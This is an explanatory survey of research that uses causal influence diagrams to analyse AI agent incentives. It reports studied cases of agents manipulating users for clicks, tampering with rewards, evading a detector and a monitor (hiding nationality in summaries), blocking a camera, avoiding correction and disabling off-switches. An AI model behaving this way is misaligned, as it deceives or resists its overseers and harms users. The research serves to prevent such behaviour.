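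### The four concepts in the sprinkler example

In their overview, Everitt and colleagues apply all four concepts to the one-step structure of the sprinkler example.

S1, the morning ground, has value of information, a response incentive and value of control. It has no instrumental control incentive because the sprinkler cannot influence it. S2, the evening grass, and R2, the reward, both have value of control and an instrumental control incentive. They come after the decision, so the sprinkler cannot observe them in advance or respond to them.

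With the earlier probabilities, direct control of the grass would raise the expected reward from 0.9 to 1, so S2's value of control is 0.1. On a dry morning, the best policy is to water, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. If the grass turned out as it would have without watering, the expected reward would be 0.1, so S2 has an instrumental control incentive.

But S1 has no value of control in this model. The right treatment works 90% of the time on both dry and wet ground, so choosing between them would not raise the sprinkler's expected reward. If the right treatment worked 95% of the time on wet ground, the diagram would be the same, but controlling S1 would raise the expected reward from 0.925 to 0.95.

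### What the criteria prove

A graphical criterion shows whether an incentive is possible for each variable in a diagram, but it never establishes that a given system has that incentive. When Everitt and colleagues attribute value of control to the variable S1, they mean that S1 has it in some model with that diagram.

A criterion is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from every model that fits the graph. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. *Agent Incentives* proves that all four criteria are sound and complete for single decisions, so improving on them requires information beyond the graph.

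The graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives has a short proof. It is sound because, if no path runs from the decision through X to utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the nested counterfactual changes nothing. To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take any graph with such a path and build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. Utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The best decision is 1, and resetting X to the value it would have if the decision were 0 reduces utility from 1 to 0.

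Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. It isn't enough to show that utility depends on a variable, because the variable may not affect which decision is best. A bonus that the agent receives whatever it does is one example. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found that it didn't show that the variable could change the best decision. They also found that the criterion, taken literally, gave wrong answers. In the grade example, it would have missed that high school is useful to know.

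A designer can therefore rely on the criteria to exclude an incentive, provided the diagram is right. When the criteria permit an incentive, the designer has to check the model's probabilities and utilities to see whether it is present. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that variables that are not d-separated are almost always statistically dependent.

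### The content recommender

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user. It has a model of the user's original opinions, and its reward is the number of clicks. The designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks.

```
Reward from actual clicks

(original opinions) ------> (influenced opinions) ----> <clicks>
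        |                           ^                       ^
        v                           |                       |
(model of opinions) ......> [posts to show] ----------------'

Reward from predicted clicks

(original opinions) ------> (influenced opinions)
        |                           ^
        v                           |
(model of opinions) ......> [posts to show] ----> <predicted clicks>
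        |                                                 ^
        '-------------------------------------------------'
```

In the first design, a path runs from the posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that users' clicks may be easier to predict when they are more emotional. If so, the system could gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

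In the second design, the reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changes no longer affect the reward. Applying all four criteria to both diagrams gives these results:

| Variable | Permitted with actual clicks | Permitted with predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Value of information, response incentive, value of control | Response incentive, value of control |
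| Model of original opinions | Value of information, response incentive, value of control | Value of information, response incentive, value of control |
| Influenced opinions | Value of control, instrumental control incentive | None |
| Actual or predicted clicks | Value of control, instrumental control incentive | Value of control, instrumental control incentive |

The redesign also removes the value of information for original opinions. The prediction depends only on the posts and the model, so a system that already has the model gains nothing by learning the user's actual opinions. This limits prying but leaves errors in the model uncorrected. The model also now feeds directly into the reward, so it has value of control, and a system might alter the model if it had some unforeseen way to do so.

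Rewarding a system for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks can change its behaviour. Suppose the system must show a user either two calm posts or two inflammatory ones. The user clicks each calm post with probability 0.5. They click the first inflammatory post with probability 0.4, but reading it agitates them, so they click the second with probability 0.8. The inflammatory posts get 1.2 clicks on average and the calm posts get 1, so a system rewarded for actual clicks shows the inflammatory posts. A prediction based on the user's original opinions would give the inflammatory posts only 0.8 clicks (0.4 each), so a system rewarded for predicted clicks shows the calm ones.

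The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the model learned from people who had already read inflammatory posts, it might predict 0.8 for the second post, and the redesigned system would choose the same posts as the first system. The diagram would not reveal this problem. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who each saw only one post. They also caution that having no incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it.

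### Right probabilities, wrong arrows

For value of information, an ordinary influence diagram is enough, but most of the program's other concepts need causal arrows. A small variation on the recommender shows why. Let D be 1 if the system shows an inflammatory post and 0 if it shows a calm one. Let W be 1 if the user becomes agitated, and let U be the number of clicks. Suppose that

W = D and U = W + D

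An inflammatory post then always agitates the user and gets two clicks, one because of the post itself and one because of the agitation, while a calm post gets none.

Someone with only records of posts, moods and clicks might notice that U always equals 2D. They could then draw arrows from D to W and from D to U, but not from W to U. Like the diagram with the moisture gauge, theirs would be correct as an ordinary influence diagram. But it would have no path from the post through agitation to clicks, so the criterion would rule out an instrumental control incentive on agitation.

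In the true mechanism, the user's agitation affects clicks. If the system showed the inflammatory post but the user stayed calm, it would get one click instead of two. More records of the same kind would not expose a diagram that omits this effect, because users in those records are agitated exactly when they see the inflammatory post. To find the mistake, someone would have to calm or agitate users by other means and see whether their clicks changed.

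### Influence without an incentive to control

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected that an agent may influence a variable even when it has no instrumental control incentive on it. The redesigned recommender can do this. Suppose the original user would click each inflammatory post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Two inflammatory posts are then predicted to get 1.2 clicks in total, compared with 1 for the calm posts, so the system shows the inflammatory ones and agitates the user, even though it gains nothing from the agitation.

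This does not contradict the theorem, since *Agent Incentives* states that the concept excludes side effects, but it undermines any inference from "no instrumental control incentive" to "no manipulation". In their overview, also from 2021, Everitt and colleagues included the issues raised by Armstrong and Gorman among the limitations they were analysing. They also planned to look for broader concepts, because an objective can encourage influence as a side effect.

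Carey supplies such a concept in his thesis. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy moves W away from the value it would have under some baseline policy. The modeller chooses the baseline, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c, and the condition is roughly

E[δ(W under π, W under the baseline)] > c

for every optimal policy π. If the baseline for the recommender is to show calm posts, there is an impact incentive on the user's mood when the original user prefers inflammatory posts, but not when they prefer calm ones.

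The graphical criterion requires only that the decision can affect W and can affect utility, not necessarily by the same path. It is sound and complete, but it excludes very little, because every variable downstream of a decision meets it whenever that decision can affect utility. So a diagram can sometimes show that an agent has nothing to gain from changing a person's opinions, but if the agent's decision affects those opinions, a diagram can hardly ever show that the agent will leave them unchanged.

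Carey also describes a case, which he credits to Paul Christiano, where the answer depends on what one counts as the agent. A Q-learner is a reinforcement learner that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on the path from action to reward and can have an instrumental control incentive. If only the part that picks the action is the agent and the estimate is its utility, the next state is a side effect, because the estimate depends on the current state and the action.

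Both diagrams describe the same physical system, which will have the same effect on the next state whichever diagram is used. This seems a more serious problem than the missing side effects, because impact incentives can cover side effects, but no criterion can determine the boundary of the agent. Carey suggests that a more basic account of which variables are decisions might help, but says it would still be sensitive to modelling choices.

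### Several decisions

Agents usually make more than one decision. One way to apply the single-decision theory is to treat the whole policy as one decision, but then an incentive can't be tied to a particular choice. Another is to hold the other decisions fixed. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2023 post that this is often unrealistic, because the agent would adapt its other decisions if it gained a new observation or a new means of control.

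According to Carey's summary, Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt found a complete criterion for value of information in diagrams with sufficient recall in 2022. An agent has perfect recall if each decision takes account of all earlier decisions and everything the agent knew when it made them. Sufficient recall allows the agent to forget information that is no longer useful. For example, a gardener who waters the lawn on Monday and a separate greenhouse on Tuesday can forget how dry the lawn was.

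Sufficient recall lets an analyst solve the last decision first and work backwards. This method fails if, for example, two sprinklers water the same lawn, neither can detect what the other is doing, and each has information that the other could use. There is still no complete criterion for diagrams without sufficient recall. Carey's thesis proves that in many of these diagrams, an observation that existing criteria cannot rule out can be useful.

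For the other concepts, the difficulty is that an incentive at one decision may depend on the agent's policy at another. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is.

Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. An incentive may hold for every policy or for at least one, counting either all possible policies or only optimal ones. The lock's second digit has an instrumental control incentive under every optimal policy, but not under every possible policy. He shows that the single-decision criteria remain sound for response, instrumental control and impact incentives. If a criterion rules out an incentive when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, the incentive is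 absent in all four versions.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the best decision for each may depend on what the others do. Lewis Hammond, James Fox and colleagues began developing a theory of multi-agent causal influence diagrams in 2021. The overview by Everitt and colleagues presents the theory through a game between a store and a customer.

The store knows its stock level and decides whether to charge full or half price. The customer knows the price and how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy. The store earns more from a sale at full price, and pays extra rent if it is overstocked and the customer doesn't buy. The customer is always happy to buy at half price, but is happy to pay full price only if they want the product enough.

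Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree that branches at every choice and chance event. The influence diagram needs only six nodes: stock, desire, two decisions and two utilities. It also makes some independencies obvious. No arrow runs from the customer's desire to the store's profit, because desire affects profit only through the customer's decision. There is also no arrow from the stock level to the customer's utility.

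These missing arrows make part of the game solvable on its own. For any price, one can work out the customer's best decision without knowing the stock level. Game theorists call a part like this a subgame. But the tree for this game has no proper subgames, because the customer cannot tell which of several branches they are on.

The difference affects which outcomes count as reasonable. Suppose full price is 8 and half price is 4. A keen customer values the product at 10, a lukewarm one values it at 6, and 60% of customers are keen. An overstocked store pays 3 in rent if it fails to sell. Only keen customers buy at full price, while everyone buys at half price, so with normal stock full price earns 4.8 on average and half price earns 4. When the store is overstocked, the rent reduces the full-price average to 3.6, so half price is better.

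Suppose customers declare that they will never pay full price. If the store believes them, it always charges half price, and customers never have to follow through. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. But the threat isn't credible, because a keen customer who faced the full price would gain 2 by buying. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Only the version based on influence diagrams excludes this threat, because only the diagram has a subgame for the customer's decision.

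A subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist if each agent must randomise separately at each of its decisions. The group told a reader of the overview that one always exists if each agent can use a shared random draw to coordinate its own decisions, or if agents have sufficient recall.

Hammond and colleagues formalised causal games in 2023, extending structural causal influence models to several agents. Carey explains that game trees are awkward for this purpose because a variable may exist on some branches but not others, which leaves the effects of an intervention undefined.

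Causal games provide a setting for a theory of incentives among several agents, but the theory is incomplete. Even value of information works differently than in the single-agent case, since an agent can be worse off with more information if its opponents know about it and become more cautious. Carey expects that assuming equilibrium play would rule out some incentives that the single-agent criteria permit. He also thinks it could create others, because agents who anticipate each other's policies may influence one another in ways that the original arrows don't show.

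Everitt and colleagues had none of this theory when they drew diagrams of debate and comprehensive AI services in 2019. The first CID paper announced a second part on several decisions and agents, but its theorems covered only one decision. They could support a claim about an oracle that gives a single answer, but could not establish what two debaters would gain by misleading a judge or what a collection of services would do together.

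## Comparing remedies for reward tampering and manipulation

The path criterion for instrumental control incentives is especially well suited to the old problem of how to stop an agent from interfering with its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) drew the known remedies as causal influence diagrams and checked whether any path still led from the agent's action, through the process that produces its reward, to the reward. The journal *Synthese* published a revised version in 2021.

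Reward tampering means gaining reward by influencing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. The boat in Coast Runners did not tamper, because its score counter worked as built and the designers had chosen a poor measure.

### Where an agent can tamper

A reward process usually includes a program that computes the reward, sensors that supply its inputs, and some way for people to correct the program. An agent might interfere with any of these. In simplified form, the paths are:

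```
Doing the task:         [action] --> (state) --> (observation) --> <reward>
Changing the function:  [action] --> (reward function) --> <reward>
Changing the feedback:  [action] --> (feedback) --> (reward function) --> <reward>
Changing the inputs:    [action] --> (sensors) --> (observation) --> <reward>
```

An agent could change the reward function by exploiting a bug like the one in Super Mario. It could change the feedback by forging an update from its manufacturer. A self-driving car could change the inputs by exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues count changing the function and changing the feedback as one kind of tampering, since both leave the agent with the wrong reward function. Changing the inputs leaves the function intact but gives it false information.

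The running example is a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and leave the rocks out. The initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent walks past them. One tile flips the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on it, and another does the same for diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

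As in the 2019 comparison, the modeller has to decide what to draw as the reward function. The modeller also has to judge which influences on it are legitimate, and the diagram can't show which ones are.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was current-RF optimization, which already appeared among the diagrams in the 2019 comparison. Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. At step 1, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

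Standard agent: R(S_2; Θ_2) + R(S_3; Θ_3) + ...

Current-RF agent: R(S_2; Θ_1) + R(S_3; Θ_1) + ...

Evaluating plans with the current reward function cuts the link from future reward functions to future rewards. But the agent replans at every step using its reward function at the time, so its plans can change when the function does. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the function changes, push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts what its later self will do under a changed function, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later self would keep optimizing the current one.

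Suppose an agent acts for three steps. If it does its task, it receives a reward of 1 at each step. If it tampers, it spends the first step rewriting its reward function and receives 0, but the altered function then gives it 10 at each of the remaining two steps, even if it does nothing.

| Agent | Honest policy | Tampering policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | Tamper |
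| Current-RF, TI-considering | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | Work |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Work |

When the initial function scores every step, tampering no longer yields 10s, and honest work scores higher. The TI-considering agent predicts that it would sit idle after tampering, which the initial function scores as 0. The TI-ignoring agent assumes it would go back to work, but tampering would still use up a step it could have spent working.

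The two versions behave differently when the change is a correction. Suppose the current reward function gives 1 for each rock and nothing for diamonds, which are what the user wants. The direct route passes the user, who will correct the function after the first step. By taking a detour, the agent avoids the user but loses one step's reward.

The TI-considering agent expects a reward of only 1 from the direct route, because after the user corrects it, it will collect diamonds, which are worth nothing under its present reward function. It expects 2 from the detour, so it avoids the user. The TI-ignoring agent expects 3 from the direct route and 2 from the detour, so it walks past the user and, once corrected, delivers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusions about optimal agents in their grid world.

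TI-ignoring agents have their own weaknesses. They have no incentive to learn what the user wants, so if the user stood off the direct route and a visit took an extra step, the agent would skip it. They also don't protect their reward function from accidents. If rewriting the function took no time, tampering would score 3, the same as doing the intended task, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

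The guarantees also depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for instance, other people or systems can inspect the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. Rewards must depend only on states, not on what the reward function will be at the time. For TI-considering agents, the function must carry no useful information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, which seems right, since each corresponds to one missing arrow.

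### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the reward depends on a hidden variable, the reward function the user intends, as in CIRL. The user's feedback therefore no longer affects the reward directly. It can still do so by changing the agent's later actions, so under assumptions like those above, the agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

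This gives the agent a reason to consult the user. Suppose it considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be what the user wants, and that it earns 1 for delivering the right item and −1 for the wrong one. Over three steps, guessing earns 0 on average, while consulting the user in the first step and then delivering the right item earns 2.

As with CIRL, the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the hidden function. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended function or the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative, or trust feedback that it has corrupted. An incentive to seek information can also make the agent too aggressive, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

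A counterfactual reward function avoids the need for that specification. The agent optimises the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Changes that the agent actually makes to the function therefore no longer affect its reward. The diagram is a twin network like the one for the counterfactual oracle. The agent must predict how the user would have responded, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both forms of learning can also require a lot of computation.

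Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn from the user but be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Neither approach stops an agent from feeding its reward function false inputs. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, which makes the goal area look full and gets the agent full reward.

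In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy called model-based utility functions, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can work out that the diamond is fake, so it gets no reward for the picture. This removes the direct link from observation to reward, so observations affect the reward only as evidence about the world.

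The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs, which is hard if they are the internal state of a neural network. The observations must also at least sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress, or the agent will have no incentive to represent progress in its beliefs. And the agent's predictive model may change with further training. For example, one model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour. So time-inconsistency returns, and designers again have to choose between agents that preserve their present model and agents that ignore future changes to it.

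In theory, a simpler remedy is a reward function that has access to the agent's full history and gives reward only while the agent follows a policy known to do the task. But someone who already has such a policy may as well program it directly.

### The shared mechanism

Apart from history-based rewards, every remedy in the paper works by keeping a sensitive variable off the causal paths the agent optimises. Current-RF optimization and belief-based rewards evaluate the future with the present reward function or predictive model. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions make the reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence.

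The proposals came from work on different problems. Schmidhuber was designing self-rewriting programs, Hibbard was studying agents that deceive their own sensors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were studying how robots could learn from people. Counterfactual reward functions were developed less independently, since Armstrong and Everitt both worked on them.

The grouping is useful because proposals that share a mechanism share its drawbacks. If a proposal relies on the present version of a variable, its designers must deal with time-inconsistency, and if it relies on a hidden variable, they must specify that variable and use more computation. None of these remedies helps if the protected reward function was bad to begin with. The analysis describes optimal agents, and Everitt and colleagues left it to others to verify that trained agents behave as predicted.

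### Experiments with physical rewards

A DeepMind team with some of the same members had already run some tests of this kind. In most simulations an agent cannot tamper, because its reward arrives through a channel outside the simulated world. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The difference between two blocks' positions encodes each reward, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other objects. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

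In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this environment to test a two-part remedy. First, the agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent can be myopic and choose whichever action has the highest approval now. Second, the rating is decoupled from the action taken. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

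For example, suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If the agent instead decouples the action it asks about from the action it takes, and tampers half the time, the ratings average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working still rates 1 higher.

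More generally, the average update to the policy π in state s is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)]

where k is the action the agent asks about, δ is its true approval and c is the corruption. The agent draws k independently of the action that causes c, so the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is always zero, so the corruption has no effect on the average update.

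This proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the ratings of that action in particular, such as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good.

In the main test, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

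| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

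The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure channel had a rate of 6%, which is presumably how often an agent with nothing to gain disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

When Uesato and colleagues checked the detector on a separate agent that tampered, it caught every tampering episode. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

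Most of the drop in tampering came with approval and myopia, before decoupling was added. Agents that learned from approval alone collected apples normally and did not go out of their way to reach a block, but they exploited one when they came near it. The comparison with the standard agent somewhat favors the agents trained on approval, because their supervisor was a neural network taken from an agent that had trained on the true rewards. Human ratings would be less accurate, and people could not supply them for the roughly 100 million steps of training. Each result is also the average of only two training runs.

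These experiments draw little on causal influence diagrams. Kumar and colleagues based their environment on a different formalism, a Markov decision process in which a corruption function alters the feedback. Uesato and colleagues analysed the learning algorithm instead of an assumed utility function, because it can be hard to tell what an algorithm optimises. Their decoupled Q-learner needs a correction for how often it queries each action. Without the correction, it receives the same feedback but can converge on a tampering policy. In the apple task, it tampered in 19% of episodes without the correction and 12% with it. A diagram that shows only the agent's objective would be the same with or without the correction.

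### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the problem from reward functions to what they call delicate variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should promote, and it may be wrong to try. They aim to remove any incentive to control such beliefs while still letting the agent pursue other effects.

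Let Z be the delicate variable, U the total reward and ā some default action. The agent scores each action a by

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

This is the expected reward if the agent takes action a but Z develops as it would have under ā. The comparison therefore excludes any gain that comes through Z.

Designers can estimate Z_ā in several ways. The most principled is to simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy. They can also use a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, or hold Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to one of these choices:

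| Proposal | Delicate variable | What replaces its real value |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimization | Reward function | The present function |
| Predicted clicks, from *Agent Incentives* | User's preferences | A frozen model of those preferences |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | The function that a safe policy would have led to |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces feedback | A separate sample from the agent's own policy |

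This extends the earlier finding about reward tampering to the manipulation of people. It also shows that all these proposals assume unintended influence on Z is unlikely to do harm. They are safe only if that is true, because their agents, like the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, can still change Z as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They say that the earlier papers had not acknowledged the need for it, and that proving it is an open problem.

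In an example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable, held at its present value, the agent sees no benefit in barging and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The method removes the incentive to push the person in but gives the agent no incentive to pull them out.

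The larger experiment uses a simulated content recommender, designed by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often, and users come to like the topics they see. Neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every ten steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. This process can favour networks that make their users easier to predict, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that determines which networks survive. They treated users' preferences as delicate but still allowed the networks to build loyalty.

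Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the drift in users' preferences. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. The method removed the incentive as intended, but preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift in this simulation, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

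Experiments on the real system generally cannot determine the path-specific effect beyond a single step, much as no experiment could distinguish the two gardens in the sprinkler example. So designers have to simulate the system or make further assumptions.

Cutting the path also rules out intentional manipulation, because intention requires the same kind of path as an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves this for its own definition of intention.

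### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) revisits approval and myopia, this time with a causal influence diagram. It proposes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, for agents whose plans may become too sophisticated for people to evaluate. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans only if the overseer can see their merit in advance.

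In the diagrams, an ordinary reinforcement learner's action affects later states, and later rewards count towards its objective, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The MONA agent's objective includes only the current reward and the current approval. Its action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to its utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

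Their statement of the theorem also lists the current state among the things the agent has an incentive to control. This is odd, because in their equations the agent observes that state before it acts. They informally explain this incentive as what an agent could gain by controlling a variable directly, which is closer to value of control. The result about later states does not depend on this.

They tested MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions:

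- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision, while cash flow was a guide only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor missed it. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
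- An agent in a grid world earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera was supposed to end the episode. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent didn't.

In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the missing path more directly by replacing the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. Approval now depended on what the summary caused, which restored a path from the action through its consequences to the reward. The model again learned to hide information about nationality in its summaries, though it was still myopic. This is good evidence that the path matters, at least in a setting this simple.

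MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also loses good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could learn such a move. In 2025, they advised developers to try better monitoring first and to keep MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

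## Comparing responses to interruption and shutdown

An agent that can't alter its reward process may still gain by stopping people from switching it off. The 2019 comparison didn't cover this problem, but in two later papers, members of the program derived from stated assumptions how different designs respond to interruption and shutdown. For the first paper, they also trained agents to test the predictions.

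### When a supervisor changes the action

If a supervisor overrides a robot's dangerous-looking actions while it learns, the robot might learn as if the overrides didn't exist, or it might learn to get around them. William Saunders and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained a filter to block bad actions and the agent learned to fool it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied which learning methods produce which outcome. They added one component to the ordinary Markov decision process:

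P_A(a | π, s)

The function gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals π(a | s). It can represent an off-switch, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. Because its input is the whole policy, an intervention in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) replaces the state with the interaction history to extend the definition to drones that observe only part of their surroundings.

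In the causal influence diagram, the decision is the policy, because the agent doesn't fully control its individual actions. Here is a simplified version:

```
(modification rule) .............> [policy]
   |          |                     |    |
   |          '----> (action 1) <---'    |
   |                     |               |
   |                     v               |
   |                 (state 2)           |
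   |                     |               |
   |                     v               |
   '---------------> (action 2) <--------'
                         |
                         v
                      <reward>
```

The information link is there because an agent can learn from training how its supervisor intervenes. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later paper from the program, warns that readers could misread the link as meaning that the agent sees each modification before it acts.

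If the best policy depends on the modification rule, the rule has a response incentive. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms. With an adversarial policy incentive, the agent gains from a policy that doesn't trigger the intervention, for example one that looks harmless to an inspector. In the diagram, the policy and the modification rule both point directly at action 1. With an adversarial state incentive, the agent gains by reaching a state where the supervisor has less power, for example by disabling the off-switch. Here the path from the policy runs through action 1 and state 2, then meets the rule's arrow at action 2.

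### What each method assumes about the next action

Like Q-learning, Sarsa is a reinforcement learning method that relies on an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action that took place towards a target. The target is the reward R plus a discounted estimate for the next state S', and the methods differ in which next action they use:

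- **Q-learning:** R + γ max Q(S', a), using the action a with the highest estimate.
- **Virtual Sarsa:** R + γ Q(S', A'), where the agent draws A' from its own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa:** R + γ Q(S', A'), where A' is the action that takes place after any modification.

The targets for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave out the possibility that someone will override the next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that both methods therefore converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. In effect, both methods optimise the policy for a diagram without the arrows from the modification rule to the actions.

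Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides of later actions, but it chooses the current action as if that action will not be overridden. Black-box methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. They respond to every arrow in the causal diagram because each one affects the total reward.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the end of a corridor, but a supervisor permanently stops it in the corridor half the time. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the off-switch, which reduces its total reward by 2. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the direct route at 10 and the detour at 8, so the agent doesn't press the button. Empirical Sarsa values the direct route at only 5, so the agent presses it.

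| Method | Modifications it takes into account | Learns to disable the off-switch? | Learns to hide its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | All | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | None | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Those to later actions | Yes | No |

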